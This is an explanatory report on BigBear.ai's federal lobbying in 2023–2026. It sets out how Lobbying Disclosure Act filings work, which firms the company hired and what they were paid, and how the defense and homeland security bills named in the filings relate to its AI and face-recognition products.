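# BigBear.ai's Federal Lobbying on Artificial Intelligence and Defense Spending

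## What BigBear.ai sells and what lobbying reports must disclose

BigBear.ai Holdings is an American company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) software and engineering services to the US armed forces, intelligence agencies and border agencies. It is based in McLean, Virginia, just outside Washington, and its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Like many federal contractors, it pays lobbyists to contact members of Congress and senior officials to try to influence laws, spending and agency decisions. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires those lobbyists to register and to file quarterly reports on their lobbying income and the subjects they lobby on. These reports are the main public record of what the company has sought from the federal government.

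### Products, results and federal money

For military customers, the company builds software that merges data from scattered sensors and manages the AI models that interpret it. It also makes simulations, called digital twins, in which planners can test changes to a supply chain or deployment before making them. Intelligence agencies buy analytics and custom engineering. Customs and transport agencies buy face recognition, tools for assessing cargo risk, and computer vision for security screening. Commercial work, such as a contract to forecast capacity at a Minnesota children's hospital, is a small part of the business.

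BigBear.ai is small for a defense contractor. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $43.6 million, 31% more than a year earlier (Scott, 2026, *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Posts $100 Million Operating Loss*). The operating loss was nearly $100 million, but $76.7 million of that was a non-cash write-down of goodwill. Management now expects full-year revenue of $150 million to $165 million (Prior, 2026, *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Surges Past Revenue Estimates*). In March it expected $135 million to $165 million.

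The backlog, the value of work the company has won but not yet done, grew 22% that quarter to $330 million. Recent wins included two five-year subcontracts, alongside the contractors SAIC and Unissant, for targeting and risk-assessment software at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). But Prior noted that customers had funded only 23% of the backlog, which is about $76 million. The remaining $250 million or so depends on money that agencies have yet to commit.

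BigBear.ai is small enough that trouble with one customer can do a lot of damage. Its revenue fell from $158.2 million in 2024 to $127.7 million in 2025, and *BigBear.ai Announces Fourth Quarter 2025 Results; Releases 2026 Financial Outlook* (2026) attributes the fourth quarter's 38% drop mainly to lower volume on Army programs. In December 2025 the company also wrote down $53.4 million of intangible assets because certain government contracts had led it to cut its forecasts. The release lists risks to investors that include government shutdowns, lapsed appropriations, automatic budget cuts, the government's power to cancel a contract with or without cause, and DOGE, the cost-cutting organization that the Trump administration set up in 2025. Nearly every contractor publishes a list like this, and lawyers write it defensively, but the drop in Army work makes this one somewhat more credible.

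### Pangiam, Ask Sage and Kevin McAleenan

Two acquisitions changed what BigBear.ai sells, and so what it might lobby for. In early 2024 it used its own shares to buy Pangiam, whose software matches travelers' faces with stored photographs at airports and borders. BigBear.ai was already well established in defense and intelligence, and the deal gave it a much larger stake in the budget of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration.

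The other purchase was Ask Sage, a platform through which government staff can use generative AI models from several vendors, including on classified or disconnected networks. *BigBear.ai Announces Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) gives the agreed price as $250 million, and the deal closed in December 2025. At the time, the company expected Ask Sage to reach about $25 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, roughly six times the 2024 figure. That would be about $6 million a quarter, more than half of the roughly $10 million by which BigBear.ai's quarterly revenue grew in the year to September 2026. This rough estimate suggests that much of the company's recent growth came from the acquisition. Ask Sage's newer clients include the FBI, NASA, the Coast Guard and the Departments of Energy and Veterans Affairs, several well outside BigBear.ai's older markets.

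Kevin McAleenan, the chief executive since January 2025, came to the company with Pangiam, which he had led. Before that he spent most of his career in government, where he ran CBP, now a BigBear.ai customer, and served as acting secretary of Homeland Security in 2019. His knowledge of those agencies is an asset to a firm that sells to them. Whether any of his dealings with them would appear in a lobbying report depends on details of the LDA.

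### How Congress provides the money

Three kinds of law affect whether an agency can buy this sort of software, and the lobbying reports name all three. An authorization act creates or continues a program, sets its rules and often states how much Congress may later spend on it, but normally provides no money. The most important one for a defense contractor is the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which the armed services committees write. An appropriations act provides the money by giving an agency legal authority to commit funds, usually for a fiscal year that starts on October 1. Other committees write these acts, with one bill for defense and another for homeland security, and if Congress passes neither an agency's bill nor a stopgap, much of that agency's work stops. Budget reconciliation is a special procedure under a 1974 law in which Congress adopts a budget resolution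 instructing particular committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. The Senate limits debate on the resulting bill, so a simple majority can pass it, while most bills need 60 votes to move forward. A reconciliation act can give agencies money directly for several years at a time, outside the yearly appropriations, as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 did for defense and homeland security. A company can therefore get a provision into the NDAA and still sell nothing if the appropriators leave the program out and no reconciliation money reaches it.

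### Who must register

Congress tightened the LDA in 2007 with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which required more frequent disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* (2021). The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate collect the filings and explain the rules in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which does not have the force of law. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the act, which neither the Clerk nor the Secretary has the power to do.

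Everything starts from the lobbying contact. This is any oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about a subject on the statute's list. The list takes in legislation, regulations, executive orders, federal programs and contracts, and nominations that need Senate approval. In Congress the covered officials are the members and their staff, including committee staff. In the executive branch the circle is much smaller:

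- the President, the Vice President and the staff of the Executive Office of the President
- officials on the five levels of the Executive Schedule, broadly the heads of departments and agencies and their senior deputies
- military officers from one-star rank up
- political appointees in what the civil service calls Schedule C

The Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a covered official leaves out career civil servants, including most of those in the Senior Executive Service. It also leaves out an Army colonel who manages a software program. A company can therefore spend months persuading the people who will write the requirements for a purchase without making a lobbying contact under the act.

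A person counts as a lobbyist if someone pays for the work, the person makes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying activities take up at least 20% of the person's time for that client over any three-month period. Lobbying activities include the contacts and the research and planning behind them. Someone at an outside firm who is hired to do little besides lobby will easily meet the 20% threshold, because only time spent on that one client counts toward the total. An employee's total includes all of his or her work for the organization, and few chief executives spend a fifth of that time lobbying.

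A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. For an organization with its own lobbyists, the limit is $16,000 in expenses. Inside Political Law's *LDA's registration thresholds increase for lobbyist employers and lobbying firms* (2025) reports that the limits were $3,000 and $14,000 until January 2025. The law adjusts them for inflation every four years.

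Once the conditions hold, the firm has 45 days to file a separate registration, form LD-1, for each client. The 45 days run from when the client hires the firm to make contacts or from the second contact, whichever comes first. The firm, now the registrant, must then file a quarterly report, form LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day, which is why the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Notices and Announcements* gave April 21 as the date for the first quarter of 2025. In early December 2026 the newest reports therefore cover July to September, and reports for the final quarter are due on January 20, 2027. The registrant must report every quarter until it files a termination report. If it does nothing for the client in a quarter, it still files and ticks a box saying so.

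### Contacts about contracts

BigBear.ai depends on federal contracts, and some of its sales communications with officials are exempt from lobbying disclosure law. When an existing contract requires a company's engineers to brief officials, those briefings are not lobbying contacts. Neither is a bid that answers a published notice and goes to the official named in it. But the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate say explicitly that the exception for contract work does not cover attempts to influence covered officials on policy or on the award of a new contract. A lobbyist who presses an assistant secretary of defense to buy BigBear.ai's software has therefore made a lobbying contact, even if no legislation is involved.

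Federal law also generally bans paying anyone a fee that depends on the award of a government contract, so a lobbying firm usually cannot take a commission on a sale. The 1989 Byrd Amendment forbids contractors to spend federal money on lobbying for an award and has its own disclosure form.

The handbook has an example that could almost describe McAleenan. The chief executive of a registrant called "Defense Contractor" flies to Washington to see a covered Pentagon official about renewing a contract. He is not a lobbyist, because he spends less than 20% of his time lobbying. His company must still count the plane ticket, a share of his salary, and the hours a research assistant spent drafting his talking points as lobbying expenses. It must do so only because it employs its own lobbyists and therefore files reports. A company that lobbies solely through outside firms files none. Those firms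 list their own employees and income, and a chief executive's meeting would not appear in either.

### What a quarterly report contains

The LD-2 is a short form with numbered lines.

| Lines | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Name, address and contact details of the registrant; name of the client |
| 8–11 | Year and quarter; boxes for an amended report, a final report or a quarter without lobbying |
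| 12 | For a lobbying firm: its lobbying income from the client, as one sum |
| 13–14 | For an organization with its own lobbyists: its total lobbying expenses and the accounting method |
| 15 | A three-letter issue code, such as DEF for defense or HOM for homeland security |
| 16 | The specific issues, in free text, with bill numbers as far as practicable |
| 17 | The chambers of Congress and the federal agencies contacted |
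| 18 | The lobbyists who worked on the issue, with any covered position they once held |
| 19 | Any foreign entity's interest in the issue |
| 20–29 | Changes to the registration, and lobbyists' convictions for offenses such as bribery or fraud |

Registrants complete lines 15 to 19 separately for each issue code. Line 18 must include any covered position a lobbyist held in the 20 years before first lobbying for that client. A covered position is a post in Congress or the executive branch that makes its holder a covered official.

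Line 12 gives only a rough figure for a firm's lobbying income from a client. If the income is below $5,000, the firm ticks a box and gives no figure. Otherwise it gives a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, so $5,700 becomes $10,000. A firm that reports $20,000 in each of four quarters may have earned as little as $60,000 over the year or nearly $100,000. The figure also excludes whatever the client paid for matters unrelated to lobbying. An organization that files for itself must include its payments to outside lobbying firms, so adding its report to theirs counts those payments twice.

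The form doesn't break down the fee by issue. If a firm reports $50,000 and lists defense, homeland security and budget matters, the whole sum might have been for any one of them. On line 16, the registrant must identify the subject but not the client's position on it, so the same bill number would appear whether the client wanted the bill passed, killed or amended. On line 17, the registrant names only the chamber or agency, such as "U.S. Senate" or "Department of Defense", and doesn't give the official, the office, the date, the number of meetings, or what was requested and answered.

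Some people who help with lobbying never appear on the form. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One meets officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, too little to make her a lobbyist. Her colleague spends 25% but doesn't count as a lobbyist either, because he meets no officials. The firm therefore need not register, however much the client pays. A retired general who advises a contractor on which office to approach, but leaves the contact to others, isn't a lobbyist for the same reason as the second lawyer.

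## The firms BigBear.ai hired and what they were paid

Before 2025, BigBear.ai seems to have had one outside lobbying firm, which worked on general AI policy. Kevin McAleenan became chief executive in January 2025, and by early May the company had hired two more firms. Another firm took on Ask Sage as a client, and BigBear.ai bought Ask Sage at the end of that year. The known fees are small, but fees for most quarters are missing.

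### The first engagement

The earliest record of the lobbying is ProPublica's *Lobbying by BigBear.ai*, compiled from congressional filings. It lists two lobbyists, Brian Papp Jr. and Joe Marinelli, both former aides to Tom Carper, then a Democratic senator from Delaware. Marinelli worked in Carper's office from 2016 to 2022. Papp worked for Carper and for Senate committees for about ten years, including about three on the staff of the committee that oversees the Department of Homeland Security. He finished in 2021 as staff director of the Finance Committee's trade subcommittee, where he handled customs issues, according to FTI Consulting's *About Brian*. That experience would have been more useful to BigBear.ai after it bought Pangiam, which had a border business.

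The registration described the work as "strategic counsel and advocacy" on AI legislation and regulation and named no bill. ProPublica lists quarterly reports from a second quarter to the following first quarter, but only the third-quarter report shows any contacts, which were with the House, the Department of Commerce and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. The other reports show no issues or agencies, which could mean that no lobbying took place in those quarters or that the data is incomplete.

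The page gives neither the firm nor the year. The firm was probably FTI Consulting, a business consultancy where Papp is a managing director in the government affairs practice. The year was probably 2023. Marinelli didn't leave the Senate until 2022, and in April 2023 NTIA asked for public comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. BigBear.ai's *Site map* also lists an undated blog post that presents the company's stance on AI safety as a response to the White House and NTIA. Contacts with NTIA in the third quarter would fit 2023 well, but NTIA was still working on AI policy in 2024, so that year is also possible. The original registration would show both the firm and the year.

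### "Education" in early 2025

The next two reports are known only from Quiver Quantitative, a website that collects data for stock investors. It reported $20,000 of BigBear.ai lobbying for the first quarter of 2025 and $50,000 for the second. Both reports gave the issue as "Education on artificial intelligence capabilities." Even allowing for rounding, the fee rose by at least 80%.

Neither post names the registrant. The earliest of the three client relationships that began in 2025 dates from April 11, after the first quarter ended, so some other firm must have earned the $20,000. The identical wording suggests that the same firm also earned the $50,000, in which case BigBear.ai kept it on while hiring others.

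That firm may have been FTI, since ProPublica shows no termination report for the earlier engagement and "education" is about as general as the description in the first registration. FTI Government Affairs (2025), the name under which FTI registers, reported exactly $20,000 for the first quarter of 2025, but the client was Katalyst Space Technologies, an Arizona company that upgrades satellites. Matching amounts are common because fees are rounded so coarsely, so this match isn't evidence of who worked for BigBear.ai.

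### Three new client relationships

Three firms have client records in the Senate's lobbying database that date from the spring of 2025:

- Venture Government Strategies, a Nashville firm formerly called Hobart Hallaway & Quayle Ventures, from April 11. The client is "BigBear.ai, LLC".
- Capital Park Partners, a consulting firm in Austin, Texas, from May 1. The client has the same name, and the firm describes its business as AI-powered decision software for national security.
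- The Nickles Group, a Washington consulting firm, from June 1. The client is now "BigBear.ai (formerly Ask Sage)", with the description "Generative AI platform."

The Nickles Group therefore began by working for Ask Sage, about five months before BigBear.ai announced the purchase. The change of name suggests that it stayed on afterward. The Nickles Group (2025) also reported $50,000 for the first quarter of 2025 from a much larger client in the same market, the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton, for work on missile defense and for monitoring defense spending and the congressional budget resolutions.

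All three firms began working for BigBear.ai in the second quarter of 2025, so each had to file six reports by the third quarter of 2026 unless it ended the work. That would total 18 reports, and a fee is known for one of them.

congress.wiki, an automated directory of lobbying filings, lists a registration and four quarterly reports by Venture, evidently for the second quarter of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. It shows four lobbyists and describes the work as defense, homeland security and budget matters.

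### Venture's report for the last quarter of 2025

Only one report gives a fee, and it is also the most informative filing on BigBear.ai's lobbying. Venture Government Strategies (2026), filed on January 19, reported a fee of $80,000 for October to December 2025. It listed three lobbyists, Kevin Yoder, Hamilton Bloom and Will Brewster, who contacted the House, the Senate, the Army, the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

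The executive offices in Venture's report either buy BigBear.ai's kind of software or oversee agencies that do. NTIA and the Commerce Department, which were on the earlier list, could affect the rules for AI, but neither is an important customer of the company. Venture's report also lists the Army. BigBear.ai's Army work shrank that same quarter, so perhaps the lobbyists were trying to win some of it back. The report doesn't show which of the three lobbyists spoke to which office.

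Yoder is a former Republican congressman from Kansas. In 2018, his last full year in the House, he became chairman of the Appropriations subcommittee that writes the homeland security spending bill. The 2026 version of that bill is one of four measures in Venture's report for BigBear.ai.

That report leaves the space for past government posts blank for all three lobbyists, so it doesn't show Yoder's House career. The blanks are probably routine. Firms seem to list past posts when they first name a lobbyist and omit them afterward. For example, the Nickles Group's report for Booz Allen lists the former House jobs of its one newly added lobbyist, Jeff Choudhry, but leaves the entries for his two continuing colleagues blank. If Venture did the same, its registration for BigBear.ai should list Yoder's House career, along with any government posts that Bloom and Brewster once held.

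The fourth lobbyist on congress.wiki, Jacob Hochberg, isn't in the year-end report and must come from another quarter's. Venture Government Strategies listed all its work in the year-end report under DEF, the code for defense, including its work on the homeland security bill. A search of that quarter's reports for the homeland security code would miss this one.

BigBear.ai's fee of $80,000 a quarter was probably more than most of Venture's clients paid. LegiStorm, a company that tracks Congress and lobbying, ranks Venture 32nd in its *Top Lobbying Firms of 2025*, with $11.56 million in the first three quarters of the year from what appear to be 84 clients, or about $46,000 per client per quarter. The average for active clients is probably somewhat higher, since some of the 84 will have joined or left partway through.

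### The filings quarter by quarter

A dash in the table marks a gap, never a zero.

| Quarter | Registrant | Reported income | Lobbyists | Offices contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and Q2, probably 2023 | Probably FTI | — | Papp, perhaps Marinelli | None shown |
| Q3, probably 2023 | Probably FTI | — | Papp, perhaps Marinelli | House, Commerce, NTIA |
| Q4 and Q1, probably 2023–24 | Probably FTI | — | Papp, perhaps Marinelli | None shown |
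| Q2–Q4 2024 | — | — | — | — |
| Q1 2025 | Unnamed firm | $20,000 | — | — |
| Q2 2025 | Unnamed firm, probably the same | $50,000 | — | — |
| Q3 2025–Q3 2026 | Same unnamed firm, if still engaged | — | — | — |
| Q2 and Q3 2025 | Venture | — | — | — |
| Q4 2025 | Venture | $80,000 | Yoder, Bloom, Brewster | House, Senate, Army, Defense, Homeland Security, Director of National Intelligence |
| Q1 2026 | Venture | — | — | — |
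| Q2 and Q3 2026 | Venture, if still engaged | — | — | — |
| Q2 2025–Q3 2026 | Capital Park Partners, if still engaged | — | — | — |
| Q2–Q4 2025 | Nickles Group, for Ask Sage | — | — | — |
| Q1–Q3 2026 | Nickles Group, for BigBear.ai | — | — | — |

The $80,000 figure comes from a different firm than the $20,000 and $50,000 figures, so the three don't show a steady rise in total spending. In the second quarter of 2025, BigBear.ai spent the $50,000 plus whatever it paid Venture and Capital Park, which could easily have brought the total above $80,000.

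### How to miscount a quarter

Only Venture's $80,000 is known for the last quarter of 2025, so a total based on it would be incomplete. It would leave out Capital Park's fee, and the unnamed firm's if that firm was still working for BigBear.ai.

A company's own lobbying report includes what it paid outside firms, so adding those firms' reports to it counts the same money twice. BigBear.ai appears to lobby only through outside firms, but suppose it also employed lobbyists and reported $200,000 in expenses for the quarter. That sum would already include Venture's $80,000, and adding the two reports would give an incorrect total of $280,000. Many larger contractors file their own reports, so this error matters more in comparisons between companies than for BigBear.ai alone.

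The client's name also varies, so searching for one version can give an incomplete total. Quiver's first two posts use "BIGBEAR.AI", while Quiver Quantitative's *Lobbying Update* on the fourth quarter uses "BIGBEAR.AI LLC". The 2025 total is $70,000 under the first name and $80,000 under the second, but the three reports add up to $150,000. Even a search for the exact name can miss a firm. The Senate's database gives the company a separate client number for each firm it hires, and congress.wiki lists only Venture as a registrant for "BigBear.ai, LLC", though Capital Park uses the same client name. The safest method is to search for every variant and check each registrant's filings.

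A third possible error is to count Ask Sage's lobbying fees from before BigBear.ai bought the company. *BigBear.ai completes $250M Ask Sage purchase* (Janney, 2026) reports that BigBear.ai announced the completed deal on December 31, 2025. Until then, the Nickles Group's fees were a separate company's expense. But the firm's client record now carries the name BigBear.ai and a start date of June 1, 2025, which makes it look as if BigBear.ai hired the firm seven months before the deal closed. The report for the last quarter of 2025 makes the mistake even easier, because it was due in January 2026, when BigBear.ai already owned Ask Sage. If Ask Sage paid what Booz Allen had paid earlier that year, including its fees would raise the quarter's known total from $80,000 to $130,000. The Nickles Group's fees belong in the total from the first quarter of 2026.

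### The fees against revenue

The three known fees for 2025 add up to $150,000, or between $135,000 and $165,000 before rounding. The total is about 0.12% of BigBear.ai's 2025 revenue of $127.7 million.

This is a minimum, and the real figure could be several times as large. If Venture also earned $80,000 in each of the second and third quarters, the unnamed firm stayed at $50,000 through December, and Capital Park earned $50,000 in each of its three quarters, the year's total would be $560,000, or 0.44% of revenue. Only the $150,000 comes from filings. Still, BigBear.ai would have had to spend nearly $1.3 million on lobbying in 2025 to reach even 1% of its revenue, and there is no sign of that in the known fees.

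Even a minimum total for 2026 can't be calculated, because no fee is known for any of the three quarters reported so far. There is no minimum for 2023 or 2024 either, so the size of the increase in 2025 is unknown. The firms and dates show that the company was hiring lobbyists in a year when its revenue fell by 19%.

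## The bills and programs named in the filings

The earlier filings, as ProPublica and Quiver Quantitative recorded them, mention only general AI policy and "education", a term that could as easily mean a product demonstration as a request for money. Venture Government Strategies was much more specific at the end of 2025. Its issue line starts with "Policies impacting AI-powered decision intelligence solutions for defense, national security, travel & transportation". ("Decision intelligence" is a marketing term for software that turns data into recommended actions.) The issue line then lists four measures.

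| Measure | Numbers in the filing | Status on December 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 Homeland Security appropriations | H.R.4213 | Pending, with a stopgap law in force |
| Fiscal 2026 Defense appropriations | H.R.4016, S.2572 | Pending, with the same stopgap in force |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | S.2296, H.R.3838, P.L.119-60 | Law since December 18 |
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act, "implementation" | H.R.1, P.L.119-21 | Law since July 4 |

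The quarter opened with a 43-day government shutdown because Congress had passed none of the annual spending bills. Lobbyists could therefore still hope to change the two appropriations bills and, for most of the quarter, the NDAA. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act was already law, so only how agencies would use its money was undecided, which is presumably why Venture added the word "implementation".

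All four measures are listed under the defense code, so the report has a single list of offices for all of them. The Army had little reason to discuss the Homeland Security bill, but the form doesn't show which offices were contacted about which measures. Congress.wiki lists homeland security and budget matters as separate subjects for BigBear.ai. Venture may have used more codes in another quarter, or the site may have taken the subjects from the filing's wording.

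### The defense authorization act

S.2296 and H.R.3838 were the Senate and House versions of the NDAA, and neither became law. Congress put the compromise text into a third bill, S.1071, which became P.L.119-60. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version 26 to 1 in July 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm that also lobbies. The committee's leaders filed the text unusually early, on July 16, so that senators outside the committee could offer amendments through the August recess. Venture had worked for BigBear.ai since April, early enough to seek amendments during that period.

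GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) found nearly three times as many AI measures in the final act as in the previous year's. GovWin sells market research to government contractors, and a count like this mixes binding rules with requests for studies. These sections of the act matter most to a company that sells AI software to the Pentagon:

- Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI and machine-learning systems.
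- Section 1513 requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI technology, which the department can write into its contracts.
- Section 1532 makes the department remove and exclude AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other foreign developers.
- Section 1533 creates a team to set common methods for assessing AI models, including how the department tests and documents them.
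- Section 1534 creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which staff can try out AI systems.

These rules affect Ask Sage more directly than any other BigBear.ai product because it offers models from several vendors. Section 1532 requires such a platform to keep the banned models away from military users. Common assessment methods could make adding a new model faster if one set of tests satisfies every office, or slower if the tests are added to existing approvals. Security standards could also help or hurt the company. A small supplier has fewer contracts over which to spread the cost of compliance, but Ask Sage already runs on classified networks, and new rules might hurt less experienced rivals more. BigBear.ai could reasonably have lobbied for or against nearly any of these sections.

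The changes to purchasing may matter more than the sections with AI in the title. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes a move to portfolio-based acquisition for major systems. Traditionally, a program office buys one system to meet fixed requirements. Under the new model, a senior official oversees a group of related programs and can shift effort among them more freely. A company whose software merges data from several systems has an obvious interest in selling to an official who oversees more than one.

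Section 1804 of the act also raises the threshold for certified cost data to $10 million, so companies generally do not have to give the government this data on smaller contracts. Section 1826 exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors from a number of pricing and accounting rules. A contractor is nontraditional if, in the past year, it has not performed a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. These changes would also benefit many of BigBear.ai's competitors, so they might not improve its competitive position.

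The act authorizes $900.6 billion for fiscal 2026, a total that doesn't bind the appropriators, as Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* points out.

The Pentagon can do a lot to a supplier without any new law, as an event in the same quarter shows. Ask Sage had a $49 million Army contract and a $10 million contract with the Pentagon's AI office, according to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*. Twenty-nine days after BigBear.ai announced that it would buy Ask Sage, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a free service for its own staff that does much of the same work, and it later announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok. Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's founder and by then BigBear.ai's chief technology officer, called the launch "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic". Hunterbrook's headline should be read with some caution because a sister fund trades on its reporting, but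 the Pentagon's decision was public. If BigBear.ai's lobbyists raised GenAI.mil with the Department of Defense, the filing's opening phrase about "policies" might cover it, but none of the four measures clearly does.

### Defense appropriations

The president signed the fiscal 2026 Defense appropriations act on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year. It provides about $839 billion.

The act has no single sum for AI. Congress funds broad accounts, such as Army operation and maintenance or Army research and development, and the committees divide them among programs in long tables that accompany the law. Big weapons are easy to find in these tables. Holland & Knight (2026), for example, picked out $897 million for the Navy's next fighter, the F/A-XX. Software of the kind BigBear.ai sells is often a small part of a line with a name like "information systems". In 2024 the Army awarded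 the company a five-year contract worth about $165 million for a system that tracks the readiness and location of its units, and these accounts fund work like that. H.R.4016 covers thousands of such lines, so the bill number alone doesn't show which ones a filing concerns.

The company may have cared more about getting any bill passed than about a particular line in it. Under a stopgap, agencies mostly continue the previous year's work at the previous year's rate and can't start new programs without explicit approval. Shield Capital's hosts say this has "wreaked havoc" on young defense companies. BigBear.ai had the same problem in the last quarter of 2025, when its Army work was shrinking and it needed new programs to replace that work. Large contractors with long-running production contracts can wait out a stopgap more easily.

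### Homeland Security appropriations

H.R.4213, the Homeland Security bill in Venture's report, never became law. The House Appropriations Committee approved it in June 2025, and the House passed a successor, H.R.7147, in January 2026. Senate Democrats refused to fund the department without new limits on its immigration agents, and the department's funding lapsed on February 14.

Soon after the lapse, Kevin McAleenan told investors on the *BBAI Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that most of the department's 2026 budget had become law "last Thursday" and that the plan was to fund the remaining agencies through budget reconciliation by June 1. Given what the dispute was about, those agencies were probably the ones that enforce immigration law, which might include at least part of CBP, a BigBear.ai customer. If so, Congress had postponed the part of the bill most relevant to the company.

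McAleenan also said that the new secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, meant to spend faster on projects that BigBear.ai was well placed to win, and that the company was bidding on open requests for proposals. McAleenan, who once ran the department, had good reason as chief executive to sound hopeful on an earnings call, but his remarks are the most direct public statement of why the department's budget matters to the company.

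BigBear.ai went on to win more than 20 contracts in the second quarter, according to the *Q2 2026 BigBear.ai Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2026). In October, Prior reported more than $225 million in awards since July, in homeland security and defense among other areas. The timing fits McAleenan's account that contracts were waiting for money, but it would also fit if the company had bid better or if the larger contractors it worked under had won the business. The department's AI spending is also spread across many component agencies, which GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025) describes as paying for a wide range of projects, so one bill number covers many possible customers.

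### The 2025 budget law

Neither the autumn shutdown nor the Homeland Security lapse cut off the money in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, because it came outside the yearly appropriations. For BigBear.ai the most important part is section 90004, which gives CBP $6.168 billion, available until September 30, 2029. The section lists eight purposes, and four of them are close to things the company sells or could sell:

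- scanning equipment, AI and machine learning to stop drugs from crossing the border
- surveillance technology along the land and sea borders
- the biometric entry and exit system that Congress called for in 2004
- screening people who enter or leave the country

The other purposes include aircraft and boats, initial screening of unaccompanied children, and commemorating border security events. The law doesn't divide the $6.168 billion among the purposes it lists. An earlier House version had set aside $673 million for biometric entry and exit, but the final text merged the amounts into one sum. Congress left CBP and the Department of Homeland Security to choose between, for example, face recognition cameras and patrol aircraft. A vendor would want to talk to officials about that choice, and Venture reported contacts with the department, though those contacts may have concerned something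 else.

The defense part of the law is more specific about AI. It includes $450 million for autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding (section 20002), $200 million for automation and AI to speed up audits of the Pentagon's accounts (section 20006), and $250 million for AI work at Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks.

The shipbuilding money looks like a good match for BigBear.ai, which markets simulation software to shipyards. But in December 2025 the Navy announced a $448 million investment in shipbuilding software built on products from Palantir, a far larger data company. That is almost exactly the amount in the law's shipbuilding line, so if the money came from there, almost none was left for other companies.

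### Face recognition and veriScan

No known filing for BigBear.ai, including Venture's report, uses the term "biometric" or "face recognition", although other registrants have written "facial recognition technology" on the same line of the form. The link between the company's lobbying and biometrics is inferred from the phrase "travel & transportation", the Homeland Security measures that Venture named, and a product called veriScan.

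The Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority, which runs Dulles and Reagan National airports, developed veriScan. Pangiam bought it in 2021 and brought it to BigBear.ai in 2024. The system photographs a traveler at a boarding gate or in an arrivals hall and sends the picture to a CBP matching service, which compares it with photographs the government already holds, such as those from passports and visas. At a boarding gate, a match can replace a manual passport check.

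CBP uses veriScan in Enhanced Passenger Processing, a program meant to speed up the inspection of US citizens returning from abroad. *BigBear.ai Biometrics News*, from the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that the company had deployed veriScan for the program in a dozen places by September 2025. The company added Chicago's O'Hare that autumn in a project with the city's aviation department, announced in *BigBear.ai's Biometric System Helps Secure and Speed Up International Travel*.

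The O'Hare system only partly fits the 2025 budget law. The 2004 law's biometric entry and exit system is meant to record foreign nationals, while Enhanced Passenger Processing serves citizens. Money for "screening persons" could still cover citizens, and veriScan's boarding gates are closer to the exit side of the 2004 system. But CBP has long relied on airlines and airports to buy the cameras for departures, so an airport might buy veriScan to meet demand created by CBP's program without using any of the $6.168 billion.

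A regulation may have increased demand as much as the funding did. On October 27, 2025, Homeland Security published a final rule that lets CBP photograph all foreign nationals when they enter or leave the country, at airports, seaports and land crossings. It took effect on December 26. Both dates fall in the quarter Venture's report covers, and registrants should name specific executive actions, as well as bills, as far as practicable. Venture didn't mention the rule, which is weak evidence that it didn't lobby on it, and little in the text was left to change by then.

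### The fiscal 2027 bills

No bill numbers are known from any of BigBear.ai's 2026 reports. The company's lobbyists probably moved on to the fiscal 2027 versions of the same bills, because the committees spent the spring and summer writing them.

According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the fiscal 2027 NDAA supports $1.15 trillion for national defense, over a quarter more than the previous act authorized. The House version is H.R.8800 and the Senate version is S.4784. The technology provisions in the House Armed Services Committee's text build on the 2026 purchasing changes. Section 212 would have the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, work with the new portfolio officials to find gaps and move products into regular use. Section 213 concerns regional hubs for testing. Section 212 could be worth more to BigBear.ai than another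 AI study, because products like the company's often stall between a successful trial and a lasting budget line.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a subcommittee print from June, an early draft that the full committee, the House and the Senate can all still change. It covers the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026. A late NDAA would be normal, since eight of the ten acts up to fiscal 2026 became law in December, by Greenberg Traurig's count.

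### Which laws fit which products

Venture's report establishes that it lobbied on the four measures, but linking any of them to a product requires other evidence. That evidence is strongest for Homeland Security appropriations, where the chief executive connected the budget to the company's bids, and weakest for the shipbuilding money.

| Measure | Closest product or work | Documented | Only plausible |
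|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Ask Sage and other military AI software | The act sets security and assessment rules for the Pentagon's AI | BigBear.ai sought or opposed a particular section |
| Defense appropriations | Data and planning software for the Army | Venture contacted the Army in a quarter when BigBear.ai's Army work fell | The contacts concerned money for a BigBear.ai program |
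| Homeland Security appropriations | Targeting and risk-assessment software for CBP | McAleenan told investors that the department's funding would help the company | Venture asked for a change to the bill |
| 2025 budget law, border money | veriScan and cargo screening | The law funds biometrics and AI inspection, and CBP uses veriScan | Venture discussed biometrics, or the money pays for veriScan |
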